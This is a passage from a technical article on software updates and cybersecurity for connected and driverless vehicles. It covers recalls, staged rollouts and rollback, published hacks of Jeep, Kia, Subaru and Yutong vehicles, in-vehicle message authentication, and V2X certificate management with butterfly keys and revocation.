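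It is less clear how the faulty software got into the cars. NHTSA states that the defect came from the over-the-air remedy for an earlier rear-view camera recall. Volvo's filing does not mention the cameras. Volvo's parts bulletin *R10329 BCM2 Software* (2025) adds that cars from model years 2020 to 2024 were affected only if they had received a replacement brake control module. Either those modules came with the faulty software or only they could run it. The repair certainly went out over the air, but calling the whole case an over-the-air fault would be too simple.

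The bulletin also shows that repairs can create combinations of hardware and software that the factory never built. The US recall covered 11,469 cars, including 5,161 XC90s from the 2025 model year but only four XC40s and one C40. A manufacturer that chose its test cars by model and year could easily miss the XC40s and the C40, because their models would appear safe. Records of the actual parts and software in each vehicle are therefore important for testing an update as well as for sending it.

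Owners also had to install the repair. On July 15, a month after the recall began, about 1,000 cars, or roughly 9%, still lacked it. NHTSA issued an urgent warning and advised those owners to switch off the two driving modes until they had the new software. Waymo, by contrast, had installed its school-bus hotfix on every affected vehicle in 12 days.

### What a staged rollout can catch

Unlike human drivers, vehicles with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so releasing an update to the whole fleet at once exposes every vehicle to any regression in it. In a staged rollout, the manufacturer sends the update to a small group first, watches for problems and adds more vehicles only if none appear.

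How much a small group can reveal depends on how often the fault occurs. Suppose an update causes one dangerous event per 10,000 vehicle-days, where a vehicle-day is one vehicle in service for one day. If the events are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* vehicle-days is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Vehicle-days | Chance of at least one event | Time with 100 vehicles | Time with 3,000 vehicles |
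|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10% | 10 days | 8 hours |
| 10,000 | about 63% | 100 days | just over 3 days |
| 30,000 | about 95% | 300 days | 10 days |

This rate is realistic. Waymo's fleet of 3,067 vehicles received 12 citations in 51 days, or about one per 13,000 vehicle-days. The real rate of events was higher, because some passes led to no citation. Waymo's August release also seems to have reached the fleet gradually, since its broad deployment came almost a month after the release date, and the first known event came only after that deployment. If 100 vehicles had used the new software for the first 25 days, the chance of at least one citation would have been about 18%.

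Jeep's fault was far more frequent, with 200 complaints from about 24,000 cars in four days, or about one per 500 vehicle-days. A first group of 1,000 cars would have produced about two complaints a day, enough to stop the release over the weekend if someone had been reading them. FCA US did not state in its filing whether it had staged the update.

A staged rollout limits how many more times a fault occurs after the first event, while engineers are working to recognise and stop it. If that takes 14 days and the fault occurs once per 10,000 vehicle-days, a fleet of 3,000 will have about four more events in that time, while a group of 100 will most likely have none. Staging does not reduce the average number of vehicle-days before the first event.

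The fault can be hard to recognise when the old software sometimes made the same mistake. Suppose the old software caused one event per 30,000 vehicle-days and the new software causes three. After 30,000 vehicle-days with the new version, engineers would expect three events. But the old version would produce three or more about 8% of the time, so they could not be sure that anything had changed. Investigating each event individually, as Waymo's engineers did in October, helps because it can reveal the cause long before there are enough events to show a statistical difference.

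The vehicles in a pilot group also have to meet the conditions that trigger the fault. A pilot group of Volvos in Florida, however large, would probably never have coasted downhill for 90 seconds. A robotaxi release tested only in July would meet few school buses. Manufacturers can choose groups that cover different regions, seasons and hardware versions, but they can plan only for the conditions they think of. They may learn more about a rare combination of conditions by testing it in simulation or on a track than by waiting for it to occur.

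### Going back to the old version

An ECU that keeps a copy of its previous software can restore it automatically when new software fails to start, but this would probably not have helped in any of the three cases. Volvo's brake software ran normally until a long descent, and Waymo's ADS ran normally until it encountered a school bus. In the Jeeps, the computer that reset was not the telematics unit that the update was meant to patch.

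Someone at the manufacturer therefore has to decide to return to the old version. This is fast because that version has already been tested and has a record on the road, but it also removes every other improvement in the new one. Returning to the software from before August 20 would have removed Waymo's school-bus regression but brought back any faults the newer release had fixed. Waymo instead repaired the regression in new software, and does not explain the choice in its filing.

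Reverting to old code also conflicts with rollback protection. Publishing the old code under a higher number, as with release 9 in the brake example, gets it past the version check but also brings back any security holes in it. If engineers add the security patch to the old code, they have to test the new combination, and reverting loses some of its speed advantage. A manufacturer can prepare for this by releasing security patches separately from changes in driving behaviour, so that it can withdraw a behaviour change and keep the patches.

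Rolling one computer back to its old software can also leave it incompatible with the rest of the car, or unable to read data the new version saved. The safest rollback restores a complete set of versions that the manufacturer has tested together.

A third option is to keep the old behaviour in the new software and use a setting to switch between old and new. A robotaxi company could, for example, ship a new prediction method switched off, turn it on for a few cars and turn it off again if problems appear. FCA US's backend change may have worked in a similar way. This approach adds combinations to test, since ten independent on-off switches allow 1,024 of them. The settings also need the same protection as updates.

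### Fast updates and slow ones

Fast updates matter most when the manufacturer already knows that the current software is dangerous. Each day of delay left some Volvos with brakes that could fail. Speed also matters for security patches, because attackers can study a patch to find the weakness it fixes and then target vehicles that have not installed it.

Updates are better released gradually because a repair can itself contain a fault. If NHTSA is right about the origin of Volvo's defect, a remedy for a camera problem caused a much worse brake problem. The case for gradual release is even clearer for Jeep's update. The Drive reports that Jeep's support team told owners they could safely put it off indefinitely, so sending it over several weeks would have done very little harm.

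Whether to release a repair in stages or to every vehicle at once depends on how often the known fault causes events and how likely the repair is to introduce a worse one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis has a known fault that causes one event per 10,000 vehicle-days, or 0.3 a day across the fleet. If the company installs the repair evenly over ten days, each vehicle waits five days on average, and the delay allows about 1.5 events. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the repair contains a new fault that causes events ten times as often and would take 14 days to stop. Releasing the repair to every vehicle at once would then cause 42 events if the new fault exists, or 2.1 on average. Staging is slightly better, provided that it prevents most of those events. If the chance of a new fault is only 2%, the average falls to 0.84, and releasing at once is better.

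The answer therefore depends heavily on how often repairs introduce new faults, a figure manufacturers rarely publish. It also depends on how severe the faults are, because a robotaxi that stops too often is far less dangerous than one that fails to stop for a child. Small repairs are usually easier to check than large ones. Waymo released its hotfix with other changes to behaviour around school buses, which may have helped but make it harder to isolate the effect of each change.

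A manufacturer can offer a repair to every private car on the same day, but some owners will postpone it for weeks. Postponing protects them from a bad update such as Jeep's but leaves them exposed if they ignore a good one such as Volvo's. Manufacturers could ease this trade-off by separating urgent safety repairs from optional changes and telling owners plainly what could happen without the repair.

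A temporary restriction can give a company time to test a fix carefully. Volvo's owners could avoid the dangerous modes, and Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on the construction-zone fault. In November 2025, Austin's school district similarly asked Waymo to suspend service from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The pause would have stopped service for about eight hours a day, including both rush hours. It would also have prevented most encounters with school buses, whatever the cause of the violations, including the remote agent's wrong answer in January.

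## Cyber-attacks on vehicles and the services behind them

The Jeeps lost drive power and the Volvos lost their brakes without any attacker. An attacker who wanted to cause such failures would first need a way in, through a plug on the car, a short-range radio such as Bluetooth, the mobile connection, the servers and accounts behind the car, or a supplier. The entry point largely determines how many vehicles one attack can reach. *Safeguarding Connected Autonomous Vehicle Communication* (Aledhari, Razzak and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by the security company Upstream in which servers, keyless entry systems and mobile apps were the most common routes. At least 80% of the attacks were remote. Nearly all the published cases involve cars and buses with human drivers.

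### Physical access

Pwn2Own Automotive is a contest that pays researchers to break into car equipment through flaws the manufacturers do not yet know about. Childs (2026) counts 76 such flaws and $1,047,000 in prizes over three days in January in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*. SecurityWeek's *Infotainment, EV Charger Exploits Earn Hackers $1M at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026) reports that the Fuzzware.io team won the largest single prize, $60,000, for attacking a fast charger through its charging plug. Another team installed the video game Doom on the same model.

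Not all of the 76 flaws were ways to crash a car. On the last day, for example, every target was a charger or an infotainment unit, the computer behind the entertainment screen. The results do not give the number of vehicles exposed or list later repairs. The organiser asks contestants to disclose flaws responsibly, which normally means manufacturers get time to fix them before the details become public.

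Thieves have used physical access to attack real cars. Sghaier and colleagues mention a Toyota RAV4 stolen in 2022 through an attack on its internal network, using a device inside a JBL speaker. Such an attack requires the thief to be present and reaches only one car at a time. A robotaxi regularly carries strangers with no staff on board, so its operator has more reason than a private owner to seal the ports and monitor the cabin. Secure boot also helps by detecting altered software at the next restart.

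### Short-range radio

In 2024 the security company PCA Cyber Security found four flaws in BlueSDK, Bluetooth software that the supplier OpenSynergy sells to car makers. CyberScoop lists Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda among the affected brands, along with a fourth manufacturer that the researchers did not name. An attack called PerfektBlue combined the flaws to gain access to the infotainment system. From there an attacker could track the car, record sound inside it and copy the owner's phone contacts.

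Estimates of the danger differ widely. SecurityWeek's *Millions of Cars Exposed to Remote Hacking via PerfektBlue Attack* emphasizes the number of cars, while heise online's *PerfektBlue* rates the danger much lower than the researchers suggested. Both can be right, because millions of cars may contain the software, but an attacker has to come within Bluetooth range of each one. The driver usually also has to accept a connection, although some cars accept it automatically. The researchers demonstrated access only to the infotainment system.

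The fix was slow to reach cars. OpenSynergy learned of the flaws in June 2024 and released a fix that September, according to TechRadar's *Bluetooth security flaws could affect thousands of Mercedes, Volkswagen, Skoda cars*. Each car maker then had to build the fix into its own software. When PCA Cyber Security published its findings in 2025, it said this had not happened. Heise online describes older Volkswagen electric models as formerly vulnerable, so at least some cars have the fix.

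### The mobile connection

The best-known attack through the mobile network, and one of the oldest, took place in 2015. The researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of functions in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee while a WIRED journalist was driving it on a motorway. They entered through Uconnect, the car's connected infotainment system. *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the journalist's account of losing the transmission in front of a lorry. The researchers could also shut off the engine at low speed and disable the brakes.

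Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. It had the mobile network operator close the connection that the attack relied on, which protected many cars without any action by their owners. It also released a software repair, but owners had to download it themselves or visit a dealer. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), about 75% of the vehicles had the repair in April 2016, eight months after the company began notifying owners, and 98.6% had it by July 2017.

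The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns* quotes the company's statement that no criminal had remotely hacked one of its vehicles. The case still matters because it publicly demonstrated the full route from a mobile network to the brakes of a production car.

### The backend and owner accounts

Attackers who can send commands to the servers that control a car may not need to break into the car itself. In June 2024, Sam Curry and three other researchers found that they could control functions of many Kia cars knowing only the license plate. Curry explains in *Hacking Kia* that the attack took about 30 seconds. It gave them the owner's name, phone number and addresses, and let them add themselves as a second user whom the owner could not see. They could unlock and start many models, and use the cameras on some.

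Lakshmanan (2024), in *Hackers Could Have Remotely Controlled Kia Cars Using Only License Plates*, reports that the flaws affected almost all Kias made after 2013. Curry's table of models suggests that attackers could control far fewer of them. An attacker could locate and unlock every listed version from 2022 to 2025, but could only locate many of the 2019 versions and could do nothing to others from that year. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Get Keys to Any Kia With Just A License Plate*, Kia repaired the flaws in about two months and found no sign that criminals had used them.

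Curry and Shubham Shah found a similar problem at Subaru that November. Faulty login protection on a website for employees let them use an employee's account. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* reports that this gave them access to customer accounts and connected cars across the United States, Canada and Japan, but does not give the number of vehicles. They could lock, unlock, start and stop a car, and see its full location history for the past year, accurate to within five metres. The history for Curry's mother's car contained 1,600 positions. Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after they reported it, and Curry states that nobody had misused it.

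Neither case involved steering a car or braking it in traffic. The "stop" command is the counterpart of remote start, and Curry does not report stopping a moving car. An attacker who controls a backend can send only the commands that the vehicles accept, but a robotaxi accepts far more of them. Its operator can send it new maps, settings, destinations and driving software. A break-in at a robotaxi company that gave as much access as the one at Subaru could therefore do much more harm, unless separate checks protect the most dangerous commands.

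### Suppliers and manufacturers

A vehicle's supplier may keep access to it for years after delivery. In August 2025 the Norwegian public transport company Ruter examined the connections of two electric buses in a disused mine, where no outside signals could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

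Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach the controls for the battery and power supply over the mobile network to update and diagnose them. In theory, Yutong could also use this access to stop a bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection. Experts also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the platform's provider fixed them.

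Ruter had more than 100 Yutong buses, and EVMagz reports about 850 in Norway. Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) quotes the Danish transport company Movia as saying that neither Yutong nor a hacker could drive the buses remotely.

Yutong denies that it can even stop a bus remotely. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026) summarises the company's reply, which says this is "technically impossible" because its update system has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking. That is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding of access to the power supply. In January 2026, a British investigation agreed with Ruter that remote disabling was technically possible, but found no evidence that anyone had done it.

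The test is weaker evidence about Chinese buses in particular, because the VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates. The comparison was therefore mainly between a bus with remote updates and one without. Movia likewise said that the problem affects all vehicles with this type of electronics. *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reports that Movia now plans to tighten its bus security.

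Ruter decided to add firewalls and to delay incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before they reach a bus. This was fairly easy because the buses' critical systems had only one connection to the outside world. However, the delay also holds back urgent repairs, and if an update is encrypted, the operator may see that it is arriving but not what it will change. Staff have to update Singapore's 20 Yutong buses on site through a cable, which avoids the problem of inspecting remote updates but is too slow for a robotaxi fleet whose software changes regularly.

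### From the infotainment unit to the brakes

A broken entertainment screen is a nuisance, but an intruder who can use the computer behind it to send messages to the brakes or steering is dangerous. In modern cars, software can operate both, for functions such as automatic emergency braking and parking. In an automated vehicle, all braking and steering commands come from software.

False commands are hard to recognise on CAN, the older kind of in-vehicle network. Every ECU on a CAN cable receives every message. Each message starts with an identifier that describes its content, such as wheel speed, but the basic protocol includes no proof of who sent it. If the brake ECU acts on a command from the parking assistant, it will also act on an identical one from a hijacked ECU on the same cable.

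Manufacturers separate a vehicle's internal network into parts and put a gateway between them that passes on only the messages its rules permit. It can let the infotainment unit receive the car's speed, for example, but block any braking command from that unit. An intruder who controlled the infotainment unit would then have to take over the gateway as well or find a harmful message that the rules allow.

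Even permitted messages can cause problems. The Wrangler fault arose between two units that were meant to communicate, so a gateway that allowed their messages would not have prevented it. The receiving ECU also has to handle missing, late or nonsensical data safely.

Newer vehicle designs rely more on software to keep functions separate. When one central computer runs both entertainment and driving functions, wiring can no longer isolate them from each other. Sghaier and colleagues criticise an earlier survey for omitting attacks that begin in a low-privilege component, such as infotainment, and spread to a safety-critical one, such as collision avoidance. A company can reduce this risk by running the ADS on a separate computer, but this requires extra hardware.

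### Proving who sent a message inside the car

Manufacturers can also add proof of origin to the messages themselves. The sender computes a short tag from the message, a counter and a secret key that the receiver also has. The receiver does the same calculation and ignores the message if the tags differ. The counter lets the receiver reject old messages.

The tag has to be short, because a classic CAN message has room for only eight bytes of data. A random guess at a tag of *t* bits is right once in 2ᵗ tries on average. At 100 guesses a second, an attacker would need about 11 minutes to guess a 16-bit tag and almost two days to guess a 24-bit one. A receiver that raises an alarm after a few wrong tags makes guessing much harder. Newer versions of CAN carry up to 64 bytes, which leaves room for longer tags.

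This protects well against a foreign device on the cable, like the one in the RAV4 theft, because the device does not have the key. It protects much less against an intruder who controls an ECU that has the key. Since both sides use the same key, any ECU that can check a message can also forge one. If the infotainment unit has the key for checking speed messages, an intruder there can send false speeds with valid tags. Manufacturers can limit the damage by giving each pair or small group of ECUs its own key, but then they have many more keys to manage.

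Message authentication tags don't help if an intruder controls the driving computer, because that computer is authorised to send steering and braking commands. An independent monitor could still reject a command that would make the car swerve at high speed, but it could not easily detect a well-executed turn towards the wrong destination.

### Detecting an intruder

An intrusion detection system checks for signs of an attack or fault, such as a message that arrives too often or a speed that jumps instantly from 30 to 90 km/h. It can catch attacks that the gateway's rules and the tags let through. But a car's network carries so many normal messages that even a very low error rate produces many false alarms. If the network carries 2,000 messages a second and the detector wrongly flags one in a million, it raises about seven false alarms an hour. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis driving ten hours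 a day would produce more than 200,000 a day, too many for people to investigate. A usable detector therefore has to combine several signs before it raises an alarm, which may cause it to miss a brief attack.

Machine learning can find patterns that nobody wrote a rule for. However, Aledhari and colleagues warn that detectors based on it can make inaccurate decisions as road conditions change, making driving less safe. Sghaier and colleagues cite research in which attackers manipulated such detectors into classifying malicious traffic as harmless.

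It is also unclear what a vehicle should do after an alarm. A car with a human driver can show a warning and switch off the affected function. A driverless car has to keep driving or stop, and stopping in a motorway lane may be more dangerous than a minor intrusion. If every alarm stopped the car, an attacker could immobilise it by triggering one. A sensible response depends on which part the alarm concerns. A fault in the entertainment system can wait until the end of the trip, but after strange braking commands the car should stop at the nearest safe place.

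### Limiting what one account can do

Most in-vehicle defences would not have stopped the Kia and Subaru attacks, because the commands came from the manufacturers' real servers. The better protection is least privilege, which means giving each person, program and computer only the permissions it needs. Subaru's system gave employees very broad access. Curry notes that a young employee in Texas could look up the billing details of a car owner in California without setting off any alarm, because such searches were part of the normal job.

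A manufacturer could let support workers access only cars with open support cases and require the owner's approval to unlock them. It could also alert owners to changes. When the researchers added themselves to a friend's Subaru and unlocked it, the friend received no text message or email. A notification could have exposed the break-in within minutes, though it would not have prevented it.

For a robotaxi company, least privilege would mean that an account for assigning rides cannot change maps, and that no single account can release driving software to the fleet. Uptane applies the same idea to updates by requiring several keys. Even if an intruder got into the remote-assistance system, the vehicle's ADS should refuse advice that would lead to a collision. But the wrong answer about the Austin school bus shows that the ADS cannot always recognize harmful advice.

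### Attacks on driverless fleets

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker remotely taking over a driverless fleet or steering a robotaxi in public service. Such an attack could have gone unreported, because companies may not notice an intrusion or may keep quiet about it, and an intrusion without a crash would not appear in the crash reports that US regulators require.

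Aledhari and colleagues write that more than 126 cyber incidents against autonomous vehicles have been reported. This figure cannot be read as a count of attacks on robotaxis, because their examples concern BMW and Tesla cars and the Nissan Leaf, an ordinary electric car. A flaw in the Leaf's mobile app gave hackers access to the car's heating and battery systems.

Sghaier and colleagues describe an experiment in which a team at the University of South Carolina deceived the sensors of a Tesla Model S from outside, without changing its software. The car perceived objects that did not exist and overlooked real ones. The experiment is relevant to driverless cars because they also depend on sensors, but the Model S tested had only driver assistance and needed a human driver.

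A clean record also covers too little time to prove much. Suppose driverless services had gone 20 fleet-years without a takeover, where one fleet-year is one company's fleet in service for a year. If every fleet-year carried the same independent risk, the 95% upper bound on that risk would still be about 14% a year. The real risk changes over time and is linked across companies, because attackers choose when to strike, larger fleets make more attractive targets, and one flaw in shared software could affect several companies in the same week.

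### Is fleet takeover the gravest risk?

Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, calls cybersecurity and hacking the biggest risk of robotaxis in an interview that 林 (2026) reports in *無人計程車最大風險是駭客*. Kockelman also expects automated vehicles with good support to be five or even ten times as safe as human drivers. These opinions are compatible because good software prevents individual crashes, but all the cars in a fleet depend on the same code and servers. A single successful attack could therefore affect a whole fleet at once, and Waymo's fleet has thousands of cars.

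The opposing view is that security teams should worry most about theft, stolen data and interrupted service, because attackers have mostly caused these harms. The evidence is strongest for theft. Upstream found keyless entry among the most common targets. Thieves also stole many Kias with hardly any technical skill after learning that about five million cars on the market lacked immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key. The evidence on data is less direct, because the Kia and Subaru flaws exposed a great deal of it but the published accounts report no misuse. Jeep's faulty update interrupted service and stranded owners, but no attacker was involved.

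Past attacks are a good guide to how often each kind of harm occurs, but not to how bad the worst case could be. A company that planned only from past attacks would spend its money on door locks and customer accounts. If it planned only for the worst case, it might neglect the weak employee login through which a serious attack could begin. The same fix often helps against both common and worst-case attacks. Better login protection at Subaru, for example, would have guarded customers' travel histories as well as the commands to their cars.

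Cyber-attacks are also becoming cheaper to attempt. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attacks using AI tools had risen markedly since September. It said the methods were familiar but faster and cheaper, which would make old weaknesses such as poorly protected websites more dangerous. The Centre did not single out vehicles in its warning.

The most plausible fleet-wide attack seems to be a mass stop. To make thousands of cars crash, an attacker would have to get past the onboard checks and control each vehicle in its own traffic situation. Stopping them could take a single command that the operator already uses, or a false alarm that leads the company to suspend service. Kockelman describes this kind of harm, in which malware forces vehicles to pause until engineers fix the problem. Cars that stop in traffic lanes could also block ambulances and fire engines.

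An operator can make this harder by requiring two people to approve any command that stops more than, say, 50 vehicles. But the operator may have to stop its whole fleet within minutes if it discovers its cars are driving into closed lanes. A better design might let one person stop new trips immediately, while cars already on the road finish theirs or park somewhere safe. The two-person rule would then apply only to commands that halt cars where they are.

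## How V2X messages are signed and certificates managed

A manufacturer sets up both its cars and its servers, so it can give each the keys to authenticate the other. A car that receives V2X messages must also authenticate vehicles from other manufacturers, preferably without identifying their owners. In North America, the IEEE 1609.2 standard specifies how vehicles sign messages and how receivers check them, and the Security Credential Management System (SCMS) supplies the certificates. The cars that use this system today have human drivers, and most of its performance figures come from simulations or small test computers.

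### What one basic safety message contains

In *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication*, Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) add up the bytes in a basic safety message, such as one a car might broadcast as it approaches a junction.

| Part | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| Driving data, such as position, speed and heading | 39 |
| Header, with the time, the place and the type of application | 28 |
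| Signature | 64 |
| Full certificate, or a digest of it | 170 or 8 |
| Total | 301 or 139 |

The car signs its V2X messages with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), using the P-256 curve from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The signature covers the driving data, the header and the certificate. Including the certificate prevents an attack in which someone obtains a certificate for another sender's public key and attaches it to that sender's signed messages.

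The certificate contains the car's public key and permissions, and the region and dates for which it is valid. It is bigger than the rest of the message, so the car sends it only with every fifth message. The other four carry an eight-byte digest, a shortened hash that identifies which stored certificate the receiver should use. A receiver that has just come into range may have to wait almost half a second for the full certificate. Two cars driving towards each other, each at 50 km/h, get about 14 metres closer in that time.

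Before using the message, the receiver makes several checks:

1. It finds the sender's certificate, either in the message or in its own memory.
2. It checks the issuing authority's signature on the certificate, then the signature on that authority's own certificate, and so on up to a root authority that it already trusts.
3. It looks for the certificate on its list of revoked ones.
4. It checks that the certificate permits this type of message. A private car's certificate does not allow it to announce traffic-light timings, for example.
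5. It compares the time and place in the header with its own clock and position, and with the dates and region in the certificate.
6. It recomputes the hash and checks the message's signature with the sender's public key.

A message that passes comes from a sender with permission to broadcast it, although the position in it can still be false.

Vehicles do not encrypt these broadcasts. Every car that might come within range would need the key, and a key stored in hundreds of millions of cars would not stay secret for long. Encryption would also hide little, because anyone at the roadside can see where a car is and roughly how fast it is going. Vehicles do encrypt their certificate requests, which only the authorities need to read.

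### A thousand signatures to check each second

If 100 neighbouring cars each send ten messages a second, a receiver gets 1,000 messages a second and has one millisecond to process each. Checking the signatures at that rate is harder than carrying the messages over the radio channel. With a full certificate in every fifth message, the 100 cars send about 1.4 megabits a second, and the channel's capacity is around 6 megabits a second.

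Chen, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System*, measured how fast two small computers could check messages. A Raspberry Pi 4 took 9.7 milliseconds to check one message and its certificate, or about 104 messages a second. An Android device checked 71 a second. The researchers set the requirement at 100 messages a second in heavy traffic, but they counted only one lane and 300 metres of road. On a four-lane road, with a range of 300 metres both ahead and behind, the same traffic density gives about 800 messages a second.

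A receiver can roughly halve the work by remembering which certificates it has already checked. The Raspberry Pi would still check only around 200 messages a second, so a car in dense traffic needs either dedicated signature-checking hardware or a way to choose which messages to check, such as only those from vehicles that might cross its path. Checking selectively also helps against an attacker who floods the channel with badly signed messages, since rejecting a bad signature takes as long as accepting a good one.

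### The SCMS and its divided authorities

A car with a single certificate would broadcast the same identity ten times a second for years, and anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow it. The SCMS therefore gives each car many pseudonym certificates, which prove it is authorised without identifying it. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, expected the system to issue about 300 billion certificates a year for 300 million vehicles. The largest comparable system they knew of, which serves payment cards, issued fewer than 10 billion.

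Each car gets at least 20 certificates for every week and downloads enough for one to three years. At 20 a week, a three-year supply is 3,120 certificates. The car switches between the week's certificates, for example every five minutes. At that rate, a car driven an hour a day would use each one about four times before it expires.

The designers chose this arrangement over one USDOT had used in an earlier trial, in which each certificate was valid for its own five-minute period. Each car would have needed more than 300,000 certificates for three years, and most cars would have wasted over 95% of them while parked. The drawback of the weekly batch is that all 20 certificates are valid at once, so someone who extracts them from one car can imitate 20 cars.

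A car joins the system during manufacture, when it receives the root authorities' certificates and its own enrolment certificate in a secure environment. The car shows the enrolment certificate to the authorities when it needs pseudonym certificates, but never broadcasts it. Brecht and colleagues divided the work after enrolment so that no single organisation can link a car to its pseudonyms.

| Part of the SCMS | What it does | What it cannot see |
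|---|---|---|
| Location obscurer proxy | Replaces the car's network address with its own | The encrypted request |
| Registration authority | Checks the enrolment certificate and passes on requests | The pseudonym certificates it delivers |
| Pseudonym certificate authority | Issues the pseudonym certificates | Which car receives each one, and which belong to the same car |
| Two linkage authorities | Each supplies half of a number used for revocation | The other half |
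| Misbehavior authority | Investigates reports and publishes the revocation list | The car's enrolment certificate |

The root authority normally stays offline. If an attacker steals its key, a group of separate "electors" can vote to remove the root authority and approve a new one. Cars accept the change if enough electors have signed it.

### Butterfly key expansion

Every pseudonym certificate needs its own key pair. If a car generated all the keys itself, it would have to upload 3,120 public keys for signing and another 3,120 for encrypting the replies, over 200 kilobytes in total. Butterfly key expansion lets the authorities derive all the public keys from one short request, while only the car can compute the private keys. Chen and colleagues give the request's size as 416 bytes.

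The method uses points on an elliptic curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. *G* is a fixed public point, and *aG* means *G* added to itself *a* times. Computing *aG* from *a* is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *a* from *aG* on an ordinary computer.

1. The car chooses a secret number *a* and computes *A* = *aG*. It sends *A* to the registration authority, along with a secret key for a function *f*. The function turns each value of a counter *i* into a number *f*(*i*) that looks random to anyone without the key. The counter combines the week with the certificate's number in that week.
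2. For each *i*, the registration authority computes a new public key, *A* + *f*(*i*)*G*. It shuffles these with keys from other cars and sends them on as separate requests.
3. For each request, the certificate authority picks a random number *c* and adds *cG*. It issues a certificate for the result, *A* + *f*(*i*)*G* + *cG*. It then encrypts the certificate and *c* so that only the car can read them, and returns them through the registration authority.
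4. The car computes the matching private key, *a* + *f*(*i*) + *c*.

The keys match because (*a* + *f*(*i*) + *c*)*G* = *aG* + *f*(*i*)*G* + *cG*. For example, if *a* is 5, *f*(1) is 9 and *c* is 4, the registration authority turns 5*G* into 14*G* and the certificate authority turns that into 18*G*. The car adds 5, 9 and 4 to get its private key, 18. In the real system, the numbers have up to 256 bits, and sums wrap around at the order of *G*, which is the number of different points among the multiples of *G*.

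Brecht and colleagues call *A* the caterpillar key, *A* + *f*(*i*)*G* the cocoon key and the final key the butterfly key. The registration authority computes the cocoon keys, so without *cG* it would recognise the public keys in a car's broadcasts. If it didn't shuffle the requests, the certificate authority could guess that those arriving together came from one car. In the trial version of the SCMS, the registration authority shuffles 10,000 requests or a day's worth, whichever comes first.

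The car sends a second caterpillar key, which the registration authority expands in the same way, so that the certificate authority can encrypt each reply with a different key. The certificate authority signs each encrypted reply because a dishonest registration authority could otherwise substitute its own encryption key and read the certificates.

### A proof, with small modifications

The butterfly key method went into the IEEE 1609.2.1 standard without a formal proof. Boldyreva, Kumar and Sun (2024) supplied the first one in *Provable Security Analysis of Butterfly Key Mechanism Protocol in IEEE 1609.2.1 Standard*. Kumar had also worked on the SCMS design. The proof concerns privacy, which means that an attacker cannot tell whether two butterfly keys belong to the same car, and unforgeability, which means that an attacker cannot produce a valid signature for any butterfly key.

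| Dishonest party | Privacy of the car | Forging the car's signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Protected if it uses a single certificate authority | Not possible |
| Certificate authority | Protected if the registration authority shuffles and distributes requests properly | Not possible, with a modification |
| Both, working together | None | Not possible, with a modification |

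The condition in the top row matters because a dishonest registration authority could send two cars' requests to different certificate authorities. Every certificate shows who issued it, so the two cars would be easy to tell apart.

The modification for unforgeability replaces *c* with a hash of *c* and the cocoon key, so that a dishonest certificate authority gains nothing by choosing *c* cleverly. Privacy requires a small change to the encryption so that nobody can construct a reply that opens with two different keys. Boldyreva and colleagues know of no attack on the unmodified protocol. The changes fill gaps in the proof, but they add so little work that a standards committee has little reason to leave them out. The researchers also found a way for the certificate authority to reuse one random value when it encrypts many replies. For a week's 20 certificates, the authority would need 21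 of the slow curve multiplications instead of 40.

Even in the bottom row, the authorities cannot sign with the car's own keys, because they never learn *a*. But a dishonest certificate authority can still issue valid certificates for cars that don't exist.

### Revoking thousands of certificates with two numbers

When a car sends false data, whether by fault or on purpose, other cars can report it, and the misbehavior authority may revoke its certificates. Listing every certificate would take about 25 kilobytes for a car with a full three-year supply. The SCMS needs only about 40 bytes, because each certificate contains a linkage value that receivers can calculate once the authorities publish two secret numbers.

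Each linkage authority picks a random starting seed for the car and computes a new seed every week. For authority 1, with the identity number id₁, the seed for week *w* is

*s*₁(*w*) = hash(id₁, *s*₁(*w* − 1))

It uses that seed as an encryption key to compute a value *p*₁(*w*, *n*) for the car's *n*th certificate that week. Authority 2 does the same with its own seeds. The certificate authority combines the two values bit by bit, an operation written ⊕, to get the nine-byte linkage value in the certificate:

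*L*(*w*, *n*) = *p*₁(*w*, *n*) ⊕ *p*₂(*w*, *n*)

To revoke the car from week *w*, the misbehavior authority publishes *s*₁(*w*) and *s*₂(*w*). Every receiver can then calculate the car's linkage values from that week onward and reject any certificate that contains one of them. Nobody can reverse the hash, so the car's earlier messages remain unlinkable.

The misbehavior authority must get these seeds from the other authorities. It asks the certificate authority which request led to the reported certificate and passes the answer to the registration authority. The registration authority blocks the car from getting new certificates and provides codes that identify the car's two chains of seeds, without revealing its enrolment certificate. Each linkage authority then hands over its seed for the current week.

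### Why revocation takes time

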